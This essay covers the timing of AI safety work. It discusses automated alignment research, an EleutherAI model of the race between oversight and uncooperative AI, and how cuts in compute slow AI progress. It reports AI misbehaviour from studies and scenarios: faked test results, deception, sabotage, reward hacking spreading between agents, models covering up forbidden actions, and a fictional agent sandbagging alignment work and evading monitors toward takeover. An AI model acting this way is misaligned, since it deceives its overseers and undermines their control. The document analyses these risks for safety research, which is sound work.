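- P is the probability that AI comes soon, divided by the probability that it comes later.
- N is how relevant today's work would be to the "soon" problem, divided by how relevant it would be to the "later" one.
- R is the total work that the "later" problem would eventually receive, divided by the total for the "soon" problem.

R matters because Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each doubling of that total then adds the same amount to the chance, so an extra year of work adds a tenth as much if the problem gets ten times the work.

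Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. This made work on the "soon" problem about three times as valuable as work on the "later" one, although the researchers thought the "soon" outcome less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work later, work on the "later" problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the "soon" one. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between these two results.

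The estimates varied too much to settle the ratio. Multiplying everyone's lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. P has changed since then. The "soon" period ran to 2035, and OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 falls well inside it. A higher P makes direct research on the near-term problem look better in both models. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

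### Reasons to wait

Ord's main reason for delaying research was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he called "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or solve a problem that ordinary engineering was about to solve anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

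Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may be a field where some safety research came too early. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and they trained additional models to separate those concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. He blames most of the apparent mixing in the field's early test case, an image model, on ordinary design flaws and weak tools. Engineers later changed the design of such networks for unrelated reasons, and he now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls his argument a working hypothesis, but if he is right, much of the effort to separate concepts went into a problem that was disappearing by itself.

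Waiting also lets researchers study the dangerous systems themselves (Bostrom's "safety windfall" relies on this) and use better AI in their work. A month of research in 2028 could include work by thousands of AI agents that were not available in 2024.

### Alignment research during a pause

Opponents of a pause object that safety research is worth more when researchers have more advanced systems to study. Alignment researchers learn by building something, watching it go wrong and correcting it. A pause would leave them testing ideas on systems they can already handle, which in 2023 would have meant GPT-4 and weaker models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, and it relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Critics regard much of that work as irrelevant to the models companies went on to build. They expect a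 pause to bring back such a period, with plausible errors becoming accepted views because no experiment refutes them. They add that alignment and capability are hard to separate, since training on human feedback made language models both better behaved and more useful.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak. Researchers then had no general-purpose systems, whereas during a pause they would keep the ones they had and could still learn a lot from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain real information about the activity. The method worked on the older and smaller Claude Haiku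 3.5 as well as on Claude Opus 4.6, and in Opus 4.6 it revealed unstated beliefs that the model was being tested. This research required access to the inside of a capable model, but not a more capable model than those already available.

A more basic reply, from Carlsmith (2026) in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety progress takes time and will still take time when AI does most of the work, so the time available before the next level of capability always matters. A slowdown can also allow alignment research to continue and let developers take a further step once they have shown it to be safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, concedes that such a slowdown is much harder to arrange between countries than a halt, because an international body would struggle to approve new systems unless its members shared algorithms and other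 secrets.

The objection therefore applies mainly to a long, total halt, during which researchers might run out of things to learn from existing systems, as Calero warned.

### Having AI do the research

The most ambitious case for late work relies on having AI solve alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and test models for misbehaviour, and they confirm that these agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own ("scheming"). The agents then help gather evidence that the next generation isn't scheming either. Each generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time, until AI has primary responsibility for the research.

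AI is already good at some of this work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. In each of eight tasks typical of AI development, including aligning models against adversarial prompts, a model designed the experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out. The models were compared with the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom took part under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (margin of error 1.15 to 4.4), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so the gain comes from completing a sequence of steps faster, which extra researchers can't provide. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled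 only about every 15 months.

The tasks came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so human efficiency might have fallen just as much. Both models' efficiency fell by a similar proportion, which gives no sign that AI is improving more slowly at work without a clear score, though it may be starting from a lower level.

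Other weaknesses would matter more in alignment than in these tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was luck, while the best human experts measured that variation from the start. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human ones. In *rTaste* (2026), which asked agents to propose small experiments based on recent papers, a team of agents did no measurably better on average than a single agent using the same model, so more copies don't automatically bring better ideas. *rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of four leading companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

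### Why safety work may speed up less

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or making a program run, have a clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, don't, and experts may disagree about the answers. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

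Capability research is easier to test than alignment research. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge whether the results carry over to the real system. Later experiments expose mistakes in physics, but developers may not discover that a safety assessment was wrong until after they have deployed a misaligned system.

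AI can produce the experiments much faster, but it doesn't make the research easier to judge and may make it harder. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are harder to catch. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And they produce far more work for the same number of reviewers to check.

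A further danger is that studies may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that each of ten studies would wrongly clear a scheming system half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten will clear it about once in a thousand cases. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, every study will clear the system. The chance that all ten are wrong rises to about 5%, fifty times higher, even though no single study looks any worse. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions.

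Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't suggest that people would be reliable on their own. Not all alignment work is fuzzy, either. Researchers can deliberately train a misaligned model and test whether an auditor finds what is wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a test, and agents with access to the team's text descriptions did better than agents without them. AI can improve quickly at a task like that, but whether success at finding planted faults predicts success at finding real ones is still a fuzzy judgement.

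Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into checkable parts, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim. The first approach requires a way to tell whether the skill has carried over. In the second, some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

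Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, objects to the goal of fully automating alignment research, which he says "seems a contradiction in terms". Building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without its help. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, he would rather have automated alignment research than not, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". It seems to him that the people most enthusiastic about the approach don't feel ready either.

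### Ten years of work in three

Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes ten years of sequential work at human speed, and that the deadline is three years away. Researchers then have to go 3.3 times as fast on average. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

time needed = 10 × (1 − a + a/k) years

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Time needed |
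|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years |
| All | 2.3 times | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10 times | 5.5 years |
| 70% | 10 times | 3.7 years |
| 70% | Instant | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.9 years |

The second row generously applies Opus 5.5's result in TasteVal to the whole project, and the project still misses the deadline. At the current rate of improvement, that result would pass the required 3.3 within two months. The share of work that AI can't speed up is a more lasting obstacle. If it exceeds 30%, the project will miss the deadline however capable the AI is.

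Safety research can fall behind capability research even when AI speeds up both. If AI makes 90% of capability research ten times faster but only 50% of safety research, the same formula gives an overall speedup of 5.3 times for capability research and 1.8 times for safety research. A rise in capability that used to leave time for a year's worth of safety research would then leave time for about four months' worth.

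AI's contribution will probably grow during the three years. Suppose it can help with 80% of every step, and its speed on that part starts at the human level and doubles each year. By the deadline, researchers have done 6.3 of the ten years' work. They could have closed the gap by starting 3.7 years earlier, or they could close it by holding AI at its final level for another 1.1 years, because the work is by then going 3.3 times as fast as at the start. In this example, extra time at the end is worth much more than extra time at the start, if anyone can get it. The forum writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using up its lead on alignment research, and expects that lead to be under a month. In the example, an extra month at the end would add little more than three months of work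 at the starting pace.

The order of the work also matters. Suppose that the 20% that AI can't speed up is a separate two-year block, and that AI keeps improving at the same rate. The project takes 3.3 years if that block is done first and 4.7 years if it is done last. Researchers often can't choose the order of sequential work, but where they can, they should start with whatever AI is least likely to speed up later, such as training new people or observing systems over long periods, and leave coding and routine experiments for better AI.

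### Anthropic's choice in interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team has faced this kind of decision. It used to work mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

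His reasons come from present needs. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking, so the company needs ways to look inside them. Its models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Translating internal activity into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, already helps with this work. Lindsey cautions that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

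The new horizon ends in mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. If that target is realistic, a programme that needs five years at human speed will either finish with a great deal of help from AI or come too late. In both cases, the team loses little by postponing the parts that AI could soon do. The choice looks worse if automation takes longer than expected, or if full understanding is closer than the team believes. Cammarata thinks it may be closer, and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

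A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but together they leave fewer people on the work that would matter most if AI progress slowed. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined portfolio of work around that uncertainty. By that standard, another group should take on the long-term programme, and it would need to start soon because AI may not speed up all of the work.

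## A model of the race between oversight and uncooperative AI

The earlier estimates of how much AI could speed up safety research assumed that all of the AI labour would help, but some of it might hinder that research. Suppose a company lets AI systems build their successors and write the tests for them, and a small part of that work makes the successors harder to oversee. Those successors then do a little more work of that kind, and the company depends on them for better tests. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this race between oversight and uncooperative AI, written mainly by David Johnston. The model is a proof of concept with many uncertain inputs, and Johnston knew of no earlier attempt to quantify the problem.

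The key quantity is the uncooperative share, the fraction of AI development labour that works against human oversight. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk but concedes that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### How each kind of labour grows

The model divides the work of building AI among people, cooperative AI and uncooperative AI. Cooperative AI tends to produce systems that are easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative AI tends to produce systems that resist both. Work is classified by task, so if an AI model misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour counts as uncooperative. A task counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit of the same AI model would flag it, so nobody can measure the full uncooperative share when the work is done.

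Uncooperative labour has two sources. The first is leakage, in which people or cooperative AI systems produce it by accident. For example, engineers might reward a coding agent for passing tests and end up teaching it to fake the results. The model doesn't include leakage in the other direction, since mistakes seldom make a system more cooperative. The second source is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself, as when an agent fills the next model's training data with examples of its own bad habits.

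People and cooperative AI respond by building up coverage, a stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that deals with known kinds of misbehaviour. Coverage competes with evasion, which also has two sources. Uncooperative AI can work on avoiding detection, and AI systems become harder to check just because they get larger and stranger and do more. Problems still have to be fixed after they are found, so the model also includes a fix rate, the speed at which documented problems are fixed.

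### The equations

New uncooperative labour, before anyone intercepts it, is

G = k × (1 − u + h) + r × u

- u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, so 1 − u is the cooperative share.
- h is human labour divided by AI labour.
- k is the leakage rate, the fraction of human or cooperative work that produces uncooperative AI.
- r is self-propagation, or how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. At r = 1 they do equally well.

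Fixes intercept a fraction f of G. The total of all new labour, T, and the change in the uncooperative share are then

T = 1 − u + h + r × u − d × f × G

change in u = γ × ((1 − f) × G / T − u)

- d is the part of the intercepted work that is lost, for instance when a filter blocks an answer. The rest goes to cooperative uses, for instance after engineers retrain the model.
- γ is the turnover rate, which sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

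In the last equation, the uncooperative share of all labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour. If 5% of existing labour is uncooperative but 8% of new labour is, the overall share rises.

The fraction f depends on three stocks, each measured relative to the amount of AI labour: documented problems not yet fixed (b), fixed problems (s) and evasion (e).

f = s / (b + s + e)

change in b = m × (1 − u + h) / T − ρ × b − b

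change in s = ρ × b − s

change in e = c + a × m × u / T − e

- m is the productivity of monitoring work.
- ρ is the fix rate.
- c is the new difficulty that arrives with every increase in automation, even if no AI system is hiding anything.
- a is how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces for each unit of monitoring that a unit of cooperative labour produces. It covers both skill and effort.

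The last term for each stock subtracts the stock itself, because a fixed amount of coverage or evasion counts for less as AI labour grows. Human labour also shrinks relative to AI labour, so the change in h is −h. The full model also lets people and AI differ in leakage and monitoring skill, but the central settings make them equal, as here.

### Measuring time in doublings

All these changes are per unit of automation growth, σ = ln(A/A₀), which the model uses in place of calendar time. Here A is the amount of AI labour and A₀ is the amount at the start, so AI labour doubles every 0.69 units of σ.

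This choice avoids having to forecast the speed of takeoff. If Λ is the overall speed of AI development, then, leaving turnover aside, the uncooperative share changes at a rate of Λ × ((1 − f) × G − u × T) per month, while AI labour grows at a rate of Λ × T per month. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels Λ, so a fast takeoff passes through the same series of shares as a slow one, in fewer months.

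The cancellation works only if monitoring, fixing and the replacement of old systems all speed up along with automation.

### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting uncooperative share (u) | 5% | Audits and monitors find about 2.5%, and EleutherAI assumes they catch half |
| Starting human labour relative to AI (h) | 5 | Estimate that AI speeds up developers by about 20% |
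| Leakage (k) | 0.062 | Calculated by assuming that today's share is roughly stable |
| Self-propagation (r) | 1 | Neutral starting point, with no strong evidence |
| Fix rate (ρ) | 1.27 | Decline of known misbehaviour across Anthropic's models |
| Evasion relative to monitoring (a) | 2 | Judgement that uncooperative AI would put more effort into the contest |
| Monitoring productivity (m) and new difficulty (c) | About 1 each | Chosen so that about half of misbehaviour stays observable while AI is mostly cooperative |
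| Discarded part of intercepted work (d) | 0.7 | Rough guess that has little effect on the results |
| Turnover (γ) | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |

The starting share is based on two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning found deception in 4.8% of cases for o3 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but only in fractions of a percent once the scenarios became more realistic. The assumption that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour has weaker support, because catch rates in tests range from about 30% to 90%, depending largely on what the monitor can see.

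The fix rate has better evidence behind it, because five of Anthropic's reports score the same kinds of misbehaviour in successive generations of its models. These scores suggest that known misbehaviour halves about every four months. EleutherAI estimates that AI labour doubles every five months, and dividing five by roughly four gives the fix rate.

### The central run

With these settings, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and eventually settles near 25%. After 2.3 doublings, or about a year, AI labour reaches parity, the point at which it contributes as much to AI development as human labour does. The share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It then climbs very slowly, passing 20% more than five years after parity.

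With the central values, the equations show why the share rises even though leakage is constant and neither kind of AI reproduces better than the other.

| Relative to existing AI labour | At the start | At 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 5 | Almost 0 |
| Uncooperative AI from leakage | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Uncooperative AI from self-propagation | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fraction that fixes intercept | 28% | 19% |
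| Uncooperative AI that gets through | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| All new labour | 5.92 | 0.96 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5% | 25% |

At the start, nearly 90% of new uncooperative labour comes from leakage, and humans' large share of the work dilutes the rest. As AI takes over the work, this dilution disappears and self-propagation becomes the main source. Evasion also grows, so fixes intercept a smaller fraction of uncooperative labour. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a non-technical companion to the model, describes the critical question as what happens once misbehaviour can spread without human help.

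The balance at 25% is fragile. If the uncooperative share of AI labour rose to 30%, the uncooperative pool would get 29.6% of new production, just under its current share, so the share would drift back. With self-propagation 4% higher, the pool would get 30.4%, and its share would keep rising until almost all AI labour was uncooperative. In the central run, the tipping point is a rise in self-propagation of between 3% and 4%, far smaller than the uncertainty about its value.

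EleutherAI therefore also ran the model hundreds of times with randomly chosen inputs. About 35% of the runs stayed below 10%. Of the runs that ended above 20%, half had crossed that level by the time AI labour was about ten times human labour, years earlier than in the central run. The fastest tenth crossed it when AI and human labour were about equal. These proportions depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Self-propagation ranged from 0.85 to 1.35, so about 60% of the draws were above the level at which the central run ends in takeover. The same equations would give many more good outcomes if the range reflected a belief that uncooperative AI would usually reproduce less well than cooperative AI.

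### How close parity is

The dates above assume that AI currently speeds up development by 20%. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is too low, at least for Anthropic. If the company's pace of development has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, AI labour there is about 0.8 times human labour. At one doubling every five months, it would equal human labour in less than two months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already passed the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the rate of progress.

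Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more of this computing power, which also speeds up progress. With this adjustment, AI labour would be less than 0.5 times human labour, and parity between the two would be at least five months away.

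Assuming a nearer parity lowers the estimate of leakage as well as shifting the central run earlier. If AI already does more of the work, self-propagation explains more of today's misbehaviour and leakage explains less. With AI labour at 0.8 and today's uncooperative share still at 5%, EleutherAI's formula gives leakage of roughly 0.05, and the long-run uncooperative share falls from 25% to roughly 16%, which is still above the danger line but far from takeover.

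### What keeps the share below 10%

Each of the following changes is enough by itself to keep the long-run share below 10%, if it lasts.

| Change | Central value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less leakage | 0.062 | About 0.03 |
| Weaker self-propagation | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| More monitoring | Current effort | About 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI regards leakage and self-propagation mainly as undiscovered facts about the world, since most of what developers can do about them already counts as monitoring or fixing. The other two changes are choices. EleutherAI suggests, with many caveats, roughly tripling investment in safety relative to AI development, based on the monitoring result.

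Monitoring is more effective than fixing because problems must be found before they can be fixed. At the current fix rate, 56% of documented problems have a fix in the long run. Fixing six times as fast raises this to 88%, and going faster still adds little. Even an extremely high fix rate would only reduce the uncooperative share to about 8%.

Increasing monitoring and the fix rate together requires a smaller increase in each than changing one alone. According to the model's equations, doubling both also brings the long-run share to about 8%.

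### What this means for timing

Halving the starting share, reducing leakage from human work or making people better at monitoring does not change the long-run result, because human labour becomes a negligible part of the total and AI labour moves to the same balance wherever it starts. If the share began at 2.5% instead of 5%, more than half of the difference would disappear during the first doubling.

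A single burst of safety work fades in the same way. If a company doubles its stock of coverage this month and then returns to its old budget, the extra coverage loses half its relative value each time AI labour doubles. After 15 months, it counts for only an eighth as much. Meanwhile, growing automation brings new kinds of failure that the old monitors don't cover. Early work would last longer if it changed one of the model's constants by permanently making later monitoring cheaper or leakage rarer, which is the aim of Ord's course-setting research.

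The effect of a one-off effort fades more slowly late in the central run, because the forces raising and lowering the share nearly cancel by then. If developers cut the share once from 20% to 10% by retraining their worst systems, it would take around three years to return to 20%, according to the model's equations. This resembles Calero's argument that a month of preparation is worth more near the danger, though the reason is different. The model is also less reliable at such high shares.

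*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a separate mathematical model of competition between more and less aligned types of AI, which also supports sustained effort. In this model, even if people succeed early at selecting aligned AI, the least aligned type present eventually dominates unless they keep giving aligned systems an advantage. If people become good at this selection only late, aligned AI can still recover, but from a smaller share.

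EleutherAI's model shows no sudden change at parity, partly because it assumes constant rates, which can't produce one. The factors that decide the outcome operate before parity and for years afterwards, so a plan that only aims to reach the handover to AI researchers in good shape is incomplete. Developers would have to keep monitoring and repair in step with automation throughout.

The speed of takeoff matters more than the model's measure of time suggests. If everything speeds up together, a faster takeoff follows the same path in fewer months. But fixing a problem might still take as long as it does now, because people have to agree on what went wrong and wait for the next training run. If known misbehaviour kept halving every four months while AI labour doubled every three, the fix rate would fall from 1.27 to about 0.76, which is low enough for a takeover when everything else is at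 its central value.

By the same reasoning, a slowdown lowers the risk in this model only if safety work doesn't slow down too, and only while the slowdown lasts. Halving the speed of both automation and oversight would change only the dates. If automation slowed by half and people kept fixing problems at today's monthly pace, the long-run share would fall from 25% to about 15%. If monitoring also kept its monthly pace, the share would be about 8%, the same as after doubling both efforts.

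### If leakage suddenly jumps

Leakage may not stay constant. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional account of an intelligence explosion, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI researchers. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against the company. It tries to align its successor, Agent-4, and fails, partly because it can't judge whether it has succeeded. Agent-4 knows its goals differ from the company's, holds back on some alignment research and plans to make the next system loyal to itself.

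EleutherAI represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, meaning that 90% of well-intentioned work on new AI produces uncooperative AI. In this version, the uncooperative share is about 25% when AI labour reaches ten times human labour, at the end of Agent-3's period. Leakage then jumps, and takeover is nearly complete by the time AI labour reaches a hundred times human labour. A jump this sudden would usually show up in the observed rate of misbehaviour, because uncooperative AI needs time to develop new ways of hiding.

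Keeping the share to just over 10% would then require both monitoring and fixing to be about 30 times as effective. A company that had already tripled its monitoring would have to increase it another tenfold. It would have little time to do this, since in the scenario Agent-4 takes over from Agent-3 within four to six months. By the model's equations, suppression would also waste about 60% of all AI development labour if 70% of the intercepted work is lost.

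The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes a change of roughly that size. OpenBrain brings in enough outside researchers to quintuple its alignment expertise, shuts down Agent-4 and builds a replacement that reasons in readable English. The replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. EleutherAI estimates that the whole project slows down by a factor of ten while its investment in safety rises by a factor of ten. The slowdown makes oversight ten times as effective relative to automation. If extra investment has diminishing returns, so that ten times the money produces only about 3.2 times the progress, the two changes together improve oversight relative to automation by a factor of about 32.

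The close match is not strong evidence for either account. EleutherAI chose 0.9 before seeing the result, but it had to infer most of the other numbers from a story, and a leakage rate of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different answer. The scenario also relies on a breakthrough that makes later systems aligned, which the model can't easily represent. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*. The comparison does show the danger of planning for the wrong leakage rate. People who underestimate it will be unprepared for the effort required, and people who overestimate it will impose enormous burdens for nothing.

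### Whether misbehaviour really propagates itself

The model's most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, since most misbehaviour today doesn't. A chatbot that lies to a customer, for example, has no obvious influence on how engineers train its successor. EleutherAI makes this assumption because it expects self-propagation to become more common, and calls it a crude way of representing the trend. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%. With leakage at its central rate but no self-propagation, the share would stay at or below about 5%.

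Recent experiments show that bad behaviour can spread between AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it, which is a problem for the race model, in which a fix removes the misbehaviour it covers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that even agents based on small, openly available models could pass cheating on to stronger ones through code and shared memory.

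These results make self-propagation more plausible but don't measure it. The cheating spread between agents working at the same time, whereas self-propagation in the model means spreading from one generation of AI to the next. That could happen if developers trained new AI systems on the agents' records without removing the cheats. It is unknown whether this would happen often enough to put self-propagation near 1, and the model's results depend on differences of a few percent.

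### Constant rates and fixed policies

Even if self-propagation averages 1 today, selection could raise it. Suppose half of the uncooperative labour reproduces at 0.8 times the cooperative rate and half at 1.2 times. After one round of reproduction, the stronger half makes up 60% of the pool and the average has risen to 1.04, enough to change the outcome of the central run. New leakage would slow this rise by continuing to add weaker kinds. EleutherAI discusses such selection in an appendix but leaves it out of the main model.

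Fluctuating rates also increase the risk, because a temporary advantage for uncooperative AI can do lasting damage, while a temporary disadvantage adds little safety. In an exploratory test, moderate fluctuations reduced the share of runs that stayed below 10% from 35% to 25–29%, and large fluctuations reduced it to 20–27%.

Other simplifications make the central run too pessimistic. The model keeps policies fixed, so a company that saw misbehaviour double would keep the same safety budget. It also assumes that human labour never grows. But it assumes that fixes never disrupt cooperative work by mistake, so it understates the drawbacks of suppression.

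The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is high, because it leaves out much of what could make a loss of control permanent. In the model, uncooperative AI can hide and reproduce, but it can't attack the people and systems trying to correct it. Tripling the monitoring therefore brings the share back down even from 90%. In reality, uncooperative AI systems that did 90% of the work could probably prevent anyone from tripling the monitoring, so the model can't be used to judge whether a late intervention would work.

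The model also does not simulate interventions that begin at different dates. In each successful run, the better monitoring or faster fixing is present from the start and is permanent. The threefold increase is the amount needed in the long run, and it does not show how many months developers could wait before providing it. To find out, researchers would have to run the model with the increase starting at different times and add a way for a large uncooperative pool to block it.

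## How much time a cut in computing power buys

In EleutherAI's model, slowing automation lowers the uncooperative share only if monitoring and repair don't slow down too. One way to do this is to cut a company's research compute (the computing power it spends on experiments, AI researchers and training) without cutting its safety work.

If a company loses nine tenths of its research compute overnight, it still has its best model and can keep running it, training it further and using it for research. But the company can only add to its capability more slowly. In economists' terms, capability is a stock, and the cut reduces the flow into it.

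### Counting old training at new prices

Several well-known takeoff models, including those of the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, add up all the compute a developer has used for training and multiply the total by current software efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but becomes inaccurate after a sudden cut.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for training in its first year. In the second year, its algorithms are three times as efficient, but a tenfold cut reduces that year's training compute from 100 units to 10.

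| How the model counts effective compute after two years | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| All compute × current efficiency, with the cut applied to the whole total | 600 | 60 |
| All compute × current efficiency, with the cut applied only to new spending | 600 | 330 |
| Each unit at the efficiency of the year in which the company spent it | 400 | 130 |

The result of 60 overestimates the slowdown because it is lower than the 100 the company started with, as if the company had to throw away its model and retrain with less compute. The result of 330 underestimates the slowdown because it includes gains from applying the new algorithms to last year's training run, which didn't use them. A developer benefits from a better algorithm only by using compute to train with it, and this company has little compute left.

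The last row avoids both mistakes. Effective compute grows by 30% instead of quadrupling, so the company makes about a fifth of its normal progress, measured in doublings. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because the example assumes that algorithms improve just as fast after the cut, even though the company has less compute for experiments.

### A tenfold cut, step by step

A 2026 adaptation of the AI Futures Project's model counts compute in this last way. It assumes that research compute drops tenfold, evenly across experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and stays at that level. In the median case, getting from one capability milestone to the next then takes about 6 times as long (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

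A short derivation explains why the answer is less than ten. Effective compute grows at the rate

growth rate of E = T × S / E

- E is the effective compute accumulated so far.
- T is the training compute the company spends per year.
- S is software efficiency.

When T falls tenfold, so does the growth rate. Then it partly recovers, because S keeps rising while E hardly moves. The recovery ends when capability is growing only as fast as software efficiency, which follows its own rule:

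growth rate of S = research effort / S^b

Here b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At b = 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces. Research effort depends on compute for experiments. If cutting compute by a factor of k reduces effort by a factor of k^a, then a measures how much research relies on compute.

Now compare the company with an identical one that kept its compute, at the moment when each reaches the same capability. Call the slowdown N. The restricted company has trained at 1/k of the rate for N times as long, so it has used N/k as much compute and needs algorithms k/N times as efficient. Getting that far ahead in algorithms makes the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (k/N)^b. The slowdown is therefore

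N = k^a × (k/N)^b

and solving for N gives

N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, a tenfold cut makes progress 6.0 times slower. These values are illustrative, but they reproduce the median result. The restricted company reaches each milestone with 60% as much training compute, so its algorithms must be 1.67 times as efficient. Its lower research effort slows progress by a factor of 3.2, and new ideas are harder to find, which slows it by a further factor of 1.9.

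If ideas get harder to find very quickly, better algorithms can't make up for missing compute, and N approaches the full factor of ten. If they barely get harder to find, N falls to k^a, or 3.2. The AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys of researchers suggest that ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, which means a = 0.4. With b unchanged, the slowdown would be 5.4.

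In the simulations, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The capability level at the time of the cut matters less. With median inputs, the slowdown is between 5.2 and about 6 at different capability levels, and about 5 for a cut made two years before the Automated Coder.

Some of the assumptions lower the estimate. The baseline is a company whose compute and staff stop growing on the day of the cut, whereas a real company would have kept buying chips. The model also treats training as one continuous run, but a developer that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more time. However, a real company would move its remaining compute to wherever it helped most, which would reduce the slowdown.

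### What the starting date changes

A cut that stays in place until AI reaches some dangerous level multiplies the time that was left.

| Time left when the cut begins | Time left after a tenfold cut | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 7 to 16 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 21 months to 4 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 3.5 to 8 months |

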